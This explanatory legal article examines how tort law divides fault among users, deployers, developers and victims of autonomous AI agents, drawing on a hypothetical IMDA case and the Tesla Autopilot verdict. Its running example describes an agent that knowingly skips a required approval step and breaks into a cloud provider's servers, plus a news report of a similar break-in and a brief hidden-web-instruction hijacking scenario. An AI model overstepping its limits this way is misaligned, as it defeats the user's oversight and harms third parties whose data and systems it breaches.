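# Apportioning fault between users, deployers and developers of autonomous AI agents

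## Who are the user, the deployer and the developer of an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan several steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools that change things in the world. It can send money, delete files or log in to a company's servers while the person who gave it the task is doing something else. When an agent causes harm, the law has to decide whether the cost falls on that person, the business that built or ran the agent, the company that trained the model, or the victim. Most of the rules come from tort law, which covers civil wrongs between people who may have no contract with each other. Courts developed these rules in cases about careless drivers, employees and defective goods, and few have yet applied them to AI agents.

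### The Alice case

The running example below is a hypothetical case from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body. More than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company staff, some of them from OpenAI, Google and Meta, took part in the discussions behind the paper.

Company Y offers a personal assistant agent that operates a computer screen much as a person does. Its terms of use allow everyday tasks, such as restaurant bookings, and forbid illegal ones. They also warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that the user remains responsible when it does. Alice, a user, gives the agent a link to a document with her name, phone number and credit card details, stored on cloud provider Z's servers. Each time she sets a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact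 step, such as buying something or opening sensitive data she has not already approved.

Alice instructs her agent to sign her up for a popular class whose booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document held by Z, whose service is unexpectedly down for maintenance at that hour. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z had taken industry-standard security measures. The break-in lengthens the outage, costs Z money and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent had classed the break-in as a high-impact step that required Alice's permission, then noted that she was asleep and that the class might soon fill up. Z and the people whose data leaked want compensation.

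According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class and left it to his agent, which allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place.

Y's terms made Alice responsible for a system that she could not watch while she slept. This is nominal supervision, in which a person is formally responsible for an agent but cannot, or in practice does not, check most of what it does.

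### What each party controls

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. It chooses the training data and method, tests the model for unsafe behaviour and sets limits on its use. It has little say over what others build on the model or what users type into it. It can later cut off a customer if it serves the model from its own computers, but not if it has released the model for download.

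A toolmaker supplies the software through which the model acts. In Alice's case, this software turned the model's chosen actions, such as a click at a certain point on the screen, into real actions in a browser. The toolmaker decides what the tool can do and who may use it, but not when an agent will use it. IMDA's group assumed that the tool in Alice's case worked correctly.

Company Y built the agent from the model and the tools. It wrote the standing instructions, chose the tools, and decided whether the software would force a pause for human approval or rely on the model to ask for it. Y is a deployer, which is any business between the developer and the user that builds, runs or offers an agent based on a model.

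Many supply chains include a business that runs somebody else's agent in its own operations, but Alice's doesn't, because Y sells directly to consumers. Such a business decides which records the agent may read, change or delete, which jobs it does and which employees monitor it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives a medical example. A healthcare provider hires a contractor to supply a diagnostic system. The contractor takes a developer's model and trains it further on medical data, with help from a firm that specialises in preparing data, and may hire another firm to write the surrounding software. The healthcare provider has immediate control because it can stop using the system at any moment, but it had little influence over the design. The data firm may have had significant influence over the system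 even though it has no contact with patients.

Alice, the user, controls the task, the limits she writes into it, the data she hands over and her responses to the agent's approval requests. She does not control design flaws or an outage at Z. The third parties, those harmed without having used or supplied the agent, have the least control. Z could secure its own servers, and the strangers could choose where to keep their documents.

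IMDA's group concluded from this that the developer generally has the most control over the agent's basic behaviour, while the user knows the most about the particular use. It added that control may shift further towards the developer with the most advanced models. One company can also hold two roles. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) begins with OpenAI's release of its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. OpenAI was both developer and deployer of Operator, so if Alice had used it, there would have been no separate Company Y to sue.

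### "Provider" and "deployer" in other texts

These words have different meanings elsewhere, so a reader who moves between legal texts can easily assign a duty to the wrong company. In the European Commission's online text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. IMDA's group used "deployer" only for businesses that use agents for their own purposes, and called firms like Y "system providers".

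| Party | Term used here | IMDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Developer | Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Maker of the browser tool | Toolmaker | Tooling provider | Neither, unless the tool is itself an AI system |
| Company Y, which builds and offers the assistant | Deployer | System provider | Provider of an AI system |
| Firm that runs a bought-in agent in its own business | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
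| Freelancer who uses the assistant for paid work | User | End user | Deployer |
| Alice, who uses it privately | User | End user | Neither |
| Z and the strangers | Third parties | Third parties | Neither |

The boundaries between the EU categories are also unclear in places. According to the law firm Freshfields, Article 25 of the Act sets out conditions under which a deployer counts as the provider of a high-risk system. It is also uncertain how much control a company must have over outsourced development before it becomes the provider, a question that *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) discusses. By contrast, Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, uses the single word "owner" for anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. Company Y would be an owner under this definition, and Alice might be one too if it is read literally.

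### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Only a legal person can be a defendant, meaning a human being or an entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons but AI systems are not, so a victim has to find a human or a company behind the agent to sue.

Lawmakers could choose to give AI agents legal personality. The Law Commission points out that legal systems have granted forms of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and that the European Parliament raised the question for robots in 2017. A group of experts replied to the Parliament in an open letter that called the idea ethically and legally inappropriate. Personality might fill gaps where no human or company is liable. However, developers could use the agent to avoid liability themselves, and a judgment against an agent is worth nothing unless the agent holds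 money. Some American states have ruled out personality for AI by statute, with Idaho doing so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises such laws as premature.

The word "agent" causes some confusion because it had a legal meaning long before it had a technical one. In American law, as Kolt explains, agency is a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Alice's software is not an agent in that sense because it is not a person and cannot consent. Whether courts should still borrow rules from agency law is a separate question.

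### Being at fault and having to pay

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a delivery driver looks at his phone, runs a red light and hits a cyclist. To win, the cyclist must show that the driver owed her a duty of care, which road users owe each other, and that he breached it by taking less care than a reasonable driver would have. She must also show causation, usually by proving that she would not have been hurt but for the breach, and that her loss was of a foreseeable kind. American lawyers call much of this last element "proximate cause". In civil cases, she must generally prove that each point is more likely true than not.

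Whether someone owes a duty of care is rarely in doubt on the road, but it matters a great deal along a supply chain. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a consumer with whom it had no contract. The Law Commission considers it still unclear how far up an AI supply chain such duties reach. IMDA's group noted that harm is generally foreseeable in law if its type was foreseeable, even if the exact manner in which it came about was not.

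Reasonable care is also less than perfect care. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed a huge number of safety tests but injures a baby while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. Some such injury was probably foreseeable, since the robot moved around the same rooms as the child. But if its makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and a negligence claim against them fails.

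Under strict liability, a party can be liable even if it took proper care. If the delivery van had hit the cyclist because a brake part left the factory cracked, the manufacturer would have to compensate her in most American states even if its quality checks were excellent. She would still have to prove the defect and show that it caused the crash. An older form of strict liability, which goes back to the 1868 English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, covers certain dangerous things that escape from a person's land. In that case, a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine.

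Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that somebody else committed. For example, a delivery company is liable for its driver's carelessness on the job, however carefully it hired and trained him. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 Legal Statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology. According to the statement, an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI system, but nobody can be vicariously liable for the system itself, because the wrong must be committed by another legal person and an AI system is not one.

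So a company may have to pay even if it was not careless, as the delivery company and the brake manufacturer do. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes another example from the Taskforce's final statement, in which a hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate and will probably be liable if an AI system harms them, even if using the system was not negligent. Conversely, a careless party may pay nothing because it owed the victim no duty, its insurer pays, or a contract has moved the cost elsewhere. Sometimes no one is liable and the victim bears the loss.

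### Three disputes over one break-in

Z and the strangers would claim against the people behind the agent as third parties, mainly in tort, because they have no contract with Y or the developer. Y's clause making Alice responsible for whatever the agent does would not ordinarily bind Z, which never agreed to it, although IMDA's group thought that disclaimers might affect whether a duty of care exists or how far it extends. The strangers could also sue Z for failing to protect their documents, and any weakness in Z's security could reduce what Z itself recovers.

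Alice might have a claim of her own if, for example, the agent charged her card for a year of classes she never wanted. Y would be the obvious defendant, and the court would start with the contract between them. The disclaimer would count, but only within the limits of consumer law. Singapore, for example, restricts such terms by statute. Alice's own conduct would also matter. Mishcon de Reya describes the Taskforce's example of a person who follows an AI system's driving route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. That person's damages would probably be reduced.

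Claims among the defendants come last, often after the victim has been paid. If Z collected its whole loss from Y, Y could seek contribution, a payment from others who were also liable, and the court would then have to compare the parties' responsibility and give each a share. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that businesses along an AI supply chain will generally divide liability mainly by contract, and a developer with strong bargaining power may have made Y agree in advance to bear such losses. Y might even rely on its terms of use to claim from Alice, but the outcome would not affect Z's compensation.

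## How does shared fault become a sum each party pays?

Suppose that Z sues Alice, Company Y and the developer over the break-in, and that all three are liable. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, assigns every responsible party a percentage of the fault, including Z if its own carelessness contributed to the loss. The percentages add up to 100. What each party pays then depends on how state law applies these percentages, and the rules vary widely. If Alice has little money, Z could recover its whole loss in Massachusetts but not in Arizona, even if both juries chose the same percentages.

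### How a jury picks the percentages

Many American courts take guidance from the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The volume on shared fault is *Apportionment of Liability* (2000), part of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Under section 8, the jury considers the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or meant to cause harm. The jury also considers how strong the causal link was between the conduct and the harm. Bublick adds in *The End Game of Tort Reform* (2003) that jurors may take people's individual abilities and disabilities into account.

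A Louisiana appeal court used a more detailed list of factors, which Bublick reproduces. It covers whether the person was inattentive or aware of the danger, how great the risk was, how much the person's goal mattered, whether they had superior or inferior capacities, and whether an emergency forced them to act in haste. Alice's goal was a place in a popular class, which could hardly justify a risk to other people's data. Company Y and the developer knew far more than she did about how such agents behave. Y's warning that the agent might act unexpectedly is evidence that both Y and Alice knew of the risk.

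Evidence that is irrelevant to causation can still affect how fault is divided, as the Oregon Supreme Court held in *Lasley v. Combined Transport, Inc* (2011). A truck spilled panes of glass on a freeway, and a man had to stop his pickup in the resulting traffic jam. Another driver, Judy Clemmer, ran into the pickup, which caught fire and killed him. The jury put 22% of the fault on the truck company and 78% on Clemmer, without hearing that she was drunk. The Supreme Court held that her drinking was irrelevant to causation, because the collision would have had the same effect if she had been sober. But it was relevant to the division of fault, because it showed how far she had departed from reasonable care, so the court sent the case back. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew its model broke into servers might get a larger share than one that had overlooked the problem, even though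 the harm to Z was identical.

Other countries weigh these factors differently. Canadian courts divide liability by relative blameworthiness and do not compare the causal force of each party's acts, according to the UBC Wiki's *Torts/Apportionment of liability*. English judges consider both blameworthiness and causal force.

The percentages look more exact than they are. Edelman observes in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* that comparing negligence is now common but the theory behind it is little understood. Bublick asks what a 50% share is 50% of, since judges speak variously of fault, causation and responsibility. In *Dividing Responsibility*, Votruba (2020) used an online experiment with 210 American adults to test how far people agree on the shares. The participants read about a driver who speeds along a wet, foggy road and hits a bus that has run out of fuel and is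 partly blocking the lane. They divided responsibility among his driving, the weather, the bus, luck and anything else.

Participants who thought Rick negligent gave him an average share of 63%, but their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and about a quarter gave him less than half. Actual verdicts may vary less, because jurors deliberate together, which the participants did not, and can assign shares only to people and organisations, not to luck or fog. Still, a party has little chance of changing its percentage on appeal. In a 1971 decision that Votruba quotes, Minnesota's Supreme Court said it would not change a jury's division unless it had no reasonable support in the evidence or clearly went against the weight of the evidence.

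### Strictly liable and deliberate wrongdoers

Juries must sometimes compare very different kinds of liability. If the model was a defective product, the developer might be strictly liable, while Alice would be liable only if she was negligent. According to Bublick, the Restatement's drafters admit that nobody can compare the two precisely, but they reply that jurors weigh things with no common measure all the time and that running two systems in one trial would be cumbersome. A jury can still consider how dangerous the defect was and how directly it led to the harm. A developer that could not have known about the defect might get a smaller share than one that ignored warnings.

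Fault is harder to divide when one party acted deliberately. Bublick imagines a patient who dies from the combined effect of a gunshot wound and a doctor's carelessness, with a loss of $100,000, in a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share. If the shooting was a blameless accident, the doctor pays the full $100,000. If a careless hunter fired the shot, the jury might split the blame equally, and the doctor pays $50,000. If a relative planned the shooting as a murder, the jury might assign the murderer 90% of the blame, and the doctor pays $10,000. The doctor's mistake is identical in all three cases, so Bublick objects that a careless defendant benefits whenever somebody else behaves worse. Courts that compare careless with deliberate fault reply that no defendant should pay more than its fair share.

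This problem arose in Nebraska after two men raped Teena Brandon, who reported the crime to the county sheriff. The sheriff made no effort to arrest them, and within a week they murdered Brandon. Brandon's mother sued the county. The trial court assigned 85% of the $80,000 award for non-economic loss to the murderers, so the county owed about $17,000 in total. Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed this because the state's statute did not allow courts to compare careless defendants with deliberate ones. Most courts that had faced the question by 2003 also refused to compare them.

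The Restatement permits comparing deliberate and careless fault but limits the effect of the comparison. A deliberate wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss. A careless defendant must also cover the deliberate wrongdoer's share if it had a duty to protect the victim from that specific wrong. Suppose a criminal hid instructions on a web page that sent Alice's agent into Z's servers, and the jury put 80% of a $1,000,000 loss on the criminal and 20% on Company Y. If each wrongdoer paid only its own share, Y would owe $200,000. If Y owed Z a duty to guard against this kind of hijacking, the Restatement would make it liable for the full $1,000,000.

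### When the claimant was partly at fault

For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, a claimant who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing. This rule, known as contributory negligence, goes back to the English case *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809). Critics thought it absurd that a claimant who was 1% at fault should bear the entire loss. Votruba reports that 37 American states replaced the rule between 1969 and 1984 with comparative negligence, also called comparative fault, which reduces damages according to the claimant's share of the fault.

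Forty-nine of the 50 states now follow one of four versions of the law on shared fault, according to *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States*, a chart that the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer published in 2018 and updated in June 2026.

- Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep contributory negligence as a complete bar, as does the District of Columbia for most claims.
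- Ten states, including California and New York, use pure comparative fault. A claimant who is 90% at fault still recovers 10% of the loss.
- Ten states, including Colorado and Georgia, reduce the damages but give nothing to a claimant who is 50% or more at fault.
- Twenty-five states, including Texas and Illinois, reduce the damages but give nothing to a claimant who is more than 50% at fault.

South Dakota is the exception. A claimant there recovers only if their own negligence was slight in comparison with the defendant's.

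Florida abandoned pure comparative fault in 2023, and Louisiana did so for accidents from January 2026. Claimants who are more than 50% at fault now recover nothing in either state. New York adopted a similar bar in May 2026, but only for certain lawsuits over injuries in motor accidents. Some states do not apply comparative fault in product liability cases, so the rules for a claim against a developer could depend on its legal basis.

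England and Singapore have no such cut-off. Under England's Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 and Singapore's Contributory Negligence and Personal Injuries Act 1953, the judge reduces the damages by as much as seems just and equitable given the claimant's share of responsibility. The result is close to pure comparative fault, but the judge has more discretion.

In the next example, Alice is the claimant. Her agent deletes $100,000 worth of her own data, and the jury finds her 50% at fault. The table shows what she recovers at 49%, 50% and 51% fault.

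| Rule | States | Alice 49% at fault | Alice 50% at fault | Alice 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | 4 and D.C. | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | 10 | $51,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 |
| Barred at 50% | 10 | $51,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Barred above 50% | 25 | $51,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

If she is exactly 50% at fault, she recovers half her loss in Texas and nothing in Colorado. Juries may well choose that figure, because people prefer round numbers. In Votruba's experiment, about 79% of the participants who thought Rick negligent assigned him a percentage of fault that was a multiple of ten, and nearly 16% assigned him exactly 50%. Votruba concludes that the seemingly tiny difference between the two cut-offs could decide many cases.

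Alice's recovery can also depend on whose fault the court compares with hers. Suppose Company Y is 30% at fault and the developer 20%. In a state such as Hawaii, which adds the defendants' shares together, she recovers $50,000 because their total equals her own share. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, Minnesota compares the claimant with each defendant separately, so she would recover nothing there. Under that rule, a long supply chain is a disadvantage for a user who sues, because it splits the other side's fault into smaller shares.

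### When one defendant cannot pay

In an illustrative version of the break-in, Z is a blameless claimant that has lost $1,000,000. The jury assigns 20% of the fault to Alice, 50% to Company Y and 30% to the developer. Alice therefore owes $200,000 but has only $50,000, so somebody has to bear the missing $150,000.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so Z bears the part of Alice's share that she can't pay. Y pays $500,000, the developer pays $300,000 and Alice pays the $50,000 she has, so Z receives $850,000.

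Under joint and several liability, Z may collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of the three, though it cannot collect more than its loss. It would choose a company with money. That company can seek contribution from the others, normally for no more than each one's share. If Z collects everything from the developer, the developer can recover $500,000 from Y and $50,000 from Alice, and ends up paying $450,000. If Z collects from Y instead, Y can recover $300,000 from the developer and $50,000 from Alice, and ends up paying $650,000. Z's choice decides which company covers Alice's shortfall, unless the court spreads it between them.

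A third solution is reallocation, in which the court starts with several liability and then divides any uncollectible amount among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault. Y and the developer are at fault in the ratio 50 to 30, so Y pays five eighths of the uncollectible $150,000, or $93,750, and the developer pays three eighths, or $56,250.

| Rule | Alice pays | Company Y pays | Developer pays | Z receives |
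|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $50,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $850,000 |
| Joint and several, Z collects from Y | $50,000 | $650,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, Z collects from the developer | $50,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability with reallocation | $50,000 | $593,750 | $356,250 | $1,000,000 |

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018) lists seven states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability and 29 with a mixture. Connecticut is in the several-liability group but reallocates uncollectible shares as shown in the last row of the table. Oregon also reallocates them, though section 31.610 of the Oregon Revised Statutes exempts some parties from reallocation.

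Many of the mixed states use a threshold. A defendant above it can be liable for everything, while a defendant below it owes only its own share. New Jersey's threshold is 60%, according to *Joint and Several Liability Reform*, a summary by the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), which campaigns to limit liability. None of the three defendants reaches 60%, so Z would get $850,000 there. ATRA gives the Texas threshold as 50% or more, but the statute requires a defendant to be more than 50% responsible. Y's share is exactly 50%, so Y would not be jointly liable in Texas. At 51%, it would be liable for the whole $1,000,000.

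California adopted its mixed rule after cases such as *Sills v. City of Los Angeles*, as described in Kennedys' *The Consequences of Being Even 1% Liable*. A driver on drugs ran a stop sign and hit another car, leaving a passenger with permanent brain damage. The passenger argued that overgrown bushes the city had failed to trim had blocked the driver's view. The jury awarded $2,160,000 and found the city 22% responsible, but the city had to pay the full amount because the driver had no money. In 1986, California's voters changed the law so that defendants pay only their own share of non-economic losses, such as pain, but remain jointly liable for economic ones. Z's loss is economic, so Z could probably still collect all of it from one defendant there.

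The two sides disagree about who should bear the shortfall when one party cannot pay. A developer that is 30% at fault can fairly complain about paying 45% of the loss. Bublick answers that several liability leaves the shortfall with a victim who may have done nothing wrong, and that courts do not explain why this is fairer than leaving it with a careless defendant. Her point seems strong when the victim is a stranger like Z and the unpaid share is a user's. Alice would often be the party least able to pay, and Z had no say in whether Y offered its agent to people like her. It also matters how these rules affect the care each company takes.

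A defendant that pays the victim cannot always recover contribution from the others at fault. Alabama combines joint and several liability with a general ban on contribution between wrongdoers, so if Z sued only the developer there, the developer could bear the entire $1,000,000 unless a contract entitled it to reimbursement. A contractual promise of this kind is an indemnity, which shifts the whole cost instead of sharing it. If Y had promised to indemnify the developer, Y would bear the full $1,000,000. Where contribution is allowed, the period for claiming it usually starts when the defendant pays the victim, so Y might face a claim from the developer after Z's own time to sue Y had run out.

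### Settlements and absent parties

The jury may also have to assign fault to people who are not in the courtroom. In Texas, a defendant can name other responsible people without making them parties to the lawsuit, according to ATRA. In a case about Tesla's Autopilot, the jury put 67% of the fault on a driver who had already settled and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. States differ on whose fault the jury counts. In 2013, Oregon juries counted the fault of people who had settled with the claimant but not of people who were immune from the claim, according to an Oregon Legislature bill from that year.

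These rules matter most under several liability. If Z sues only Company Y, and Y persuades the jury that Alice and the developer were together 50% responsible, Z gets $500,000. It has to sue Alice and the developer separately for the rest, if it can still find them and the deadline to sue hasn't passed. Under pure joint and several liability, Y would have to pay the full loss and try to recover the others' shares itself.

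Identifying who was at fault can be difficult when several agents work together. In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, law student Srinivasan describes a main agent that passes tasks to other companies' agents without any human choosing them. She points out that the deployer may not know which agents took part. If nobody recorded what passed between the agents, the court has no evidence for dividing fault. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but Srinivasan finds no rule in it for dividing liability among the companies. She proposes mandatory records of every handoff and explicit rules on who is liable.

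A party that settles before trial may pay much less than the share of fault the jury later assigns to it. Suppose that the developer settles with Z for $100,000 in a state with joint and several liability, and the jury then puts 30% of the fault on the developer. Some states subtract the settlement amount from Z's claim, so Z can still collect $900,000 from Y. If the settlement also protects the developer from contribution claims, Y recovers only Alice's $50,000 and pays $850,000 for a 50% share of the fault. The Restatement instead subtracts the settling party's share of the loss, which reduces Z's claim to $700,000. Y then pays $650,000 after Alice's contribution, and Z bears the $200,000 difference between the developer's share and the settlement.

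Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer report that in most states, a defendant that settles cannot seek contribution from another wrongdoer who remains liable to the victim after the settlement. If Company Y pays Z $700,000 to end only the claim against itself, it generally cannot recover any of that money from the developer. To keep its right to contribution, Y would have to negotiate a settlement that also releases the developer.

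## How is fault divided between a driver and the maker of a partly automated car?

In lawsuits over partly automated cars, courts have already had to divide fault between a person who was supposed to watch a machine and the company that made it. Engineers grade such cars from Level 0, where the car at most warns the driver, to Level 5, where it drives itself everywhere. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and asks the driver to take over when they end. These lawsuits are the closest decided analogy for supervised AI agents because a Level 2 driver is in much the same position as the user of such an agent.

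### The crash on Card Sound Road

The leading case is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided on 1 August 2025. The facts below come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to trial.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic. He was on Card Sound Road, which has two lanes and almost no lighting, and the cruise control would not go above 45 miles per hour there. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62, which overrode the speed control, but the car kept steering itself. He then dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it. The car ran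 a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that he had known it was his job to stop at signs. But he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning of any of them and did not brake.

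Autopilot locked drivers out when they ignored its prompts to keep their hands on the wheel, a penalty known as a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. He had already had one strikeout on the fatal trip and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access.

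### What the victims blamed Tesla for

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in strict liability, claiming that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) summarised the design claim as having three parts.

The victims first objected that McGee could use Autopilot on Card Sound Road at all. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The victims argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, which enables a feature only in approved locations. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that federal crash investigators had made a similar recommendation to six carmakers after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Tesla did not respond to the investigators' report.

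They also criticized the car for checking whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel rather than whether his eyes were on the road. Tesla argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. But the sensor could not tell an attentive driver from one who was looking at the floor. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that Autopilot's checks did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use encouraged them to trust it.

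Finally, the victims said that the car should have braked for the Tahoe or sounded an alarm, since it had detected the obstacle.

Marketing played a less direct part. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had stated in a video caption that the person in the driver's seat was only there for legal reasons. NHTSA considered the name "Autopilot" itself misleading. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had influenced his purchase. Bloom dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation because, according to the law firm WSHB, she found that Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support it. The jury could still consider the marketing as evidence for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

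*Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that the failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

### Was the driver the only cause?

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator. It said the maker of a car's safety features cannot be the legal cause of a crash if the driver overrides them.

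Tesla also had an answer to each of the design complaints. More than 70 models sold in 2019 had driver-assistance systems, and only one, the Cadillac CT6, used geofencing. Tesla considered the CT6 a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Only four models used a camera to watch the driver. Automatic braking systems of that period reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Engineers had limited them this way because a car that brakes for imaginary obstacles may be hit from behind. Tesla's software had detected the Tahoe, but in a background mode that collected data for future features and could not control the car.

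The claim that no car in 2019 could have stopped in time is a good answer to the complaint about braking. It is a weaker answer to the other two complaints, because geofencing and better monitoring would have worked by changing what McGee did rather than by stopping the car for him. Other manufacturers already sold both features, by Tesla's own count.

The main question was whether McGee would have behaved differently without Autopilot. His lawyers were not in the case, and some testimony from the victims' own experts helped Tesla. Alan Moore accepted that people also use phones in ordinary cars, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings thought McGee had relied on the car to make up for his lapses, but she admitted that she could not know whether he would have put the phone down without Autopilot. She also had no study showing that the name "Autopilot"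 confused people.

The best evidence on the other side was McGee's own testimony. He told the jury he had known he was fully responsible for the car but expected it to help if he made a mistake, and he felt it had failed him, according to Insurance Journal. Bloom had relied on similar testimony before the trial when she refused to treat him as the only possible culprit. Stempel reports that she reasoned that an admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make McGee solely responsible. A driver can know he is responsible and still relax because the car usually catches his mistakes, and the jury evidently thought this had happened here.

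### How the jury's percentages became $242.6 million

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It had to compare his careless driving with Tesla's strict liability as a manufacturer, an awkward comparison that the Restatement's drafters defend.

The compensation came to $129 million, which Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* breaks down as $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share is about $42.6 million. The remaining $86.4 million is McGee's share, which Tesla does not have to cover because Florida law uses several liability in cases like this. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already reached a confidential settlement with the victims. Under pure joint and several liability, the victims could have pursued Tesla for the whole $129 million, less a credit for that settlement.

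The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to $242.6 million. The punitive damages applied to Tesla alone, so the fault percentages did not reduce them. More than four fifths of the total therefore did not depend on how the jury divided the fault.

McGee would have recovered far less than the victims if he had sued. As Marquette Law School points out, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers, and a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states, which bar claimants who are mostly to blame. Under the general rules, only the ten states with pure comparative fault would let that driver recover a third of his loss. The same finding against a company can thus entitle a bystander to millions and the user to nothing. In the break-in, a 67% share for Alice would still leave Z with a claim against Company Y, but Alice's own claim would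 usually fail.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she held that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858).

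Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business associations joined, argues that Florida law does not require features that ordinary consumers would not expect, or warnings about obvious dangers such as distracted driving. It predicts that manufacturers will drop useful safety technology if each new feature creates a duty to add more. Tesla made the same point to Bloom, adding that the verdict would make almost every driver-assistance system on sale in 2019 defective.

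That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Florida law tells juries to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, but it doesn't make compliance a complete defence. The jury also heard evidence specific to Tesla, including its marketing and McGee's strikeouts. A carmaker without that evidence against it might have won. Causation is the harder problem for the victims, since nobody can observe what McGee would have done in a car that would not steer for him.

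Brett Schreiber, the victims' lead lawyer, accepts that the verdict reflects shared responsibility. CBT News reported that he described the verdict as a judgment on Tesla's reckless deployment of its system, not on autonomous vehicles as a whole.

Punitive damages may be the weakest part of the judgment. The jury could award them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. WSHB reports that Bloom allowed the claim because Tesla's marketing, design choices and warnings could show that it consciously disregarded a known risk. But the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2025) had refused to allow a punitive claim against Tesla over the death of another Autopilot driver, Jeremy Banner. Tesla says the two cases are materially identical and that a federal court applying Florida law must follow that decision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business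 law firm, adds that a manufacturer should not be punished if it met industry standards, worked to reduce the risk and was less to blame than the driver.

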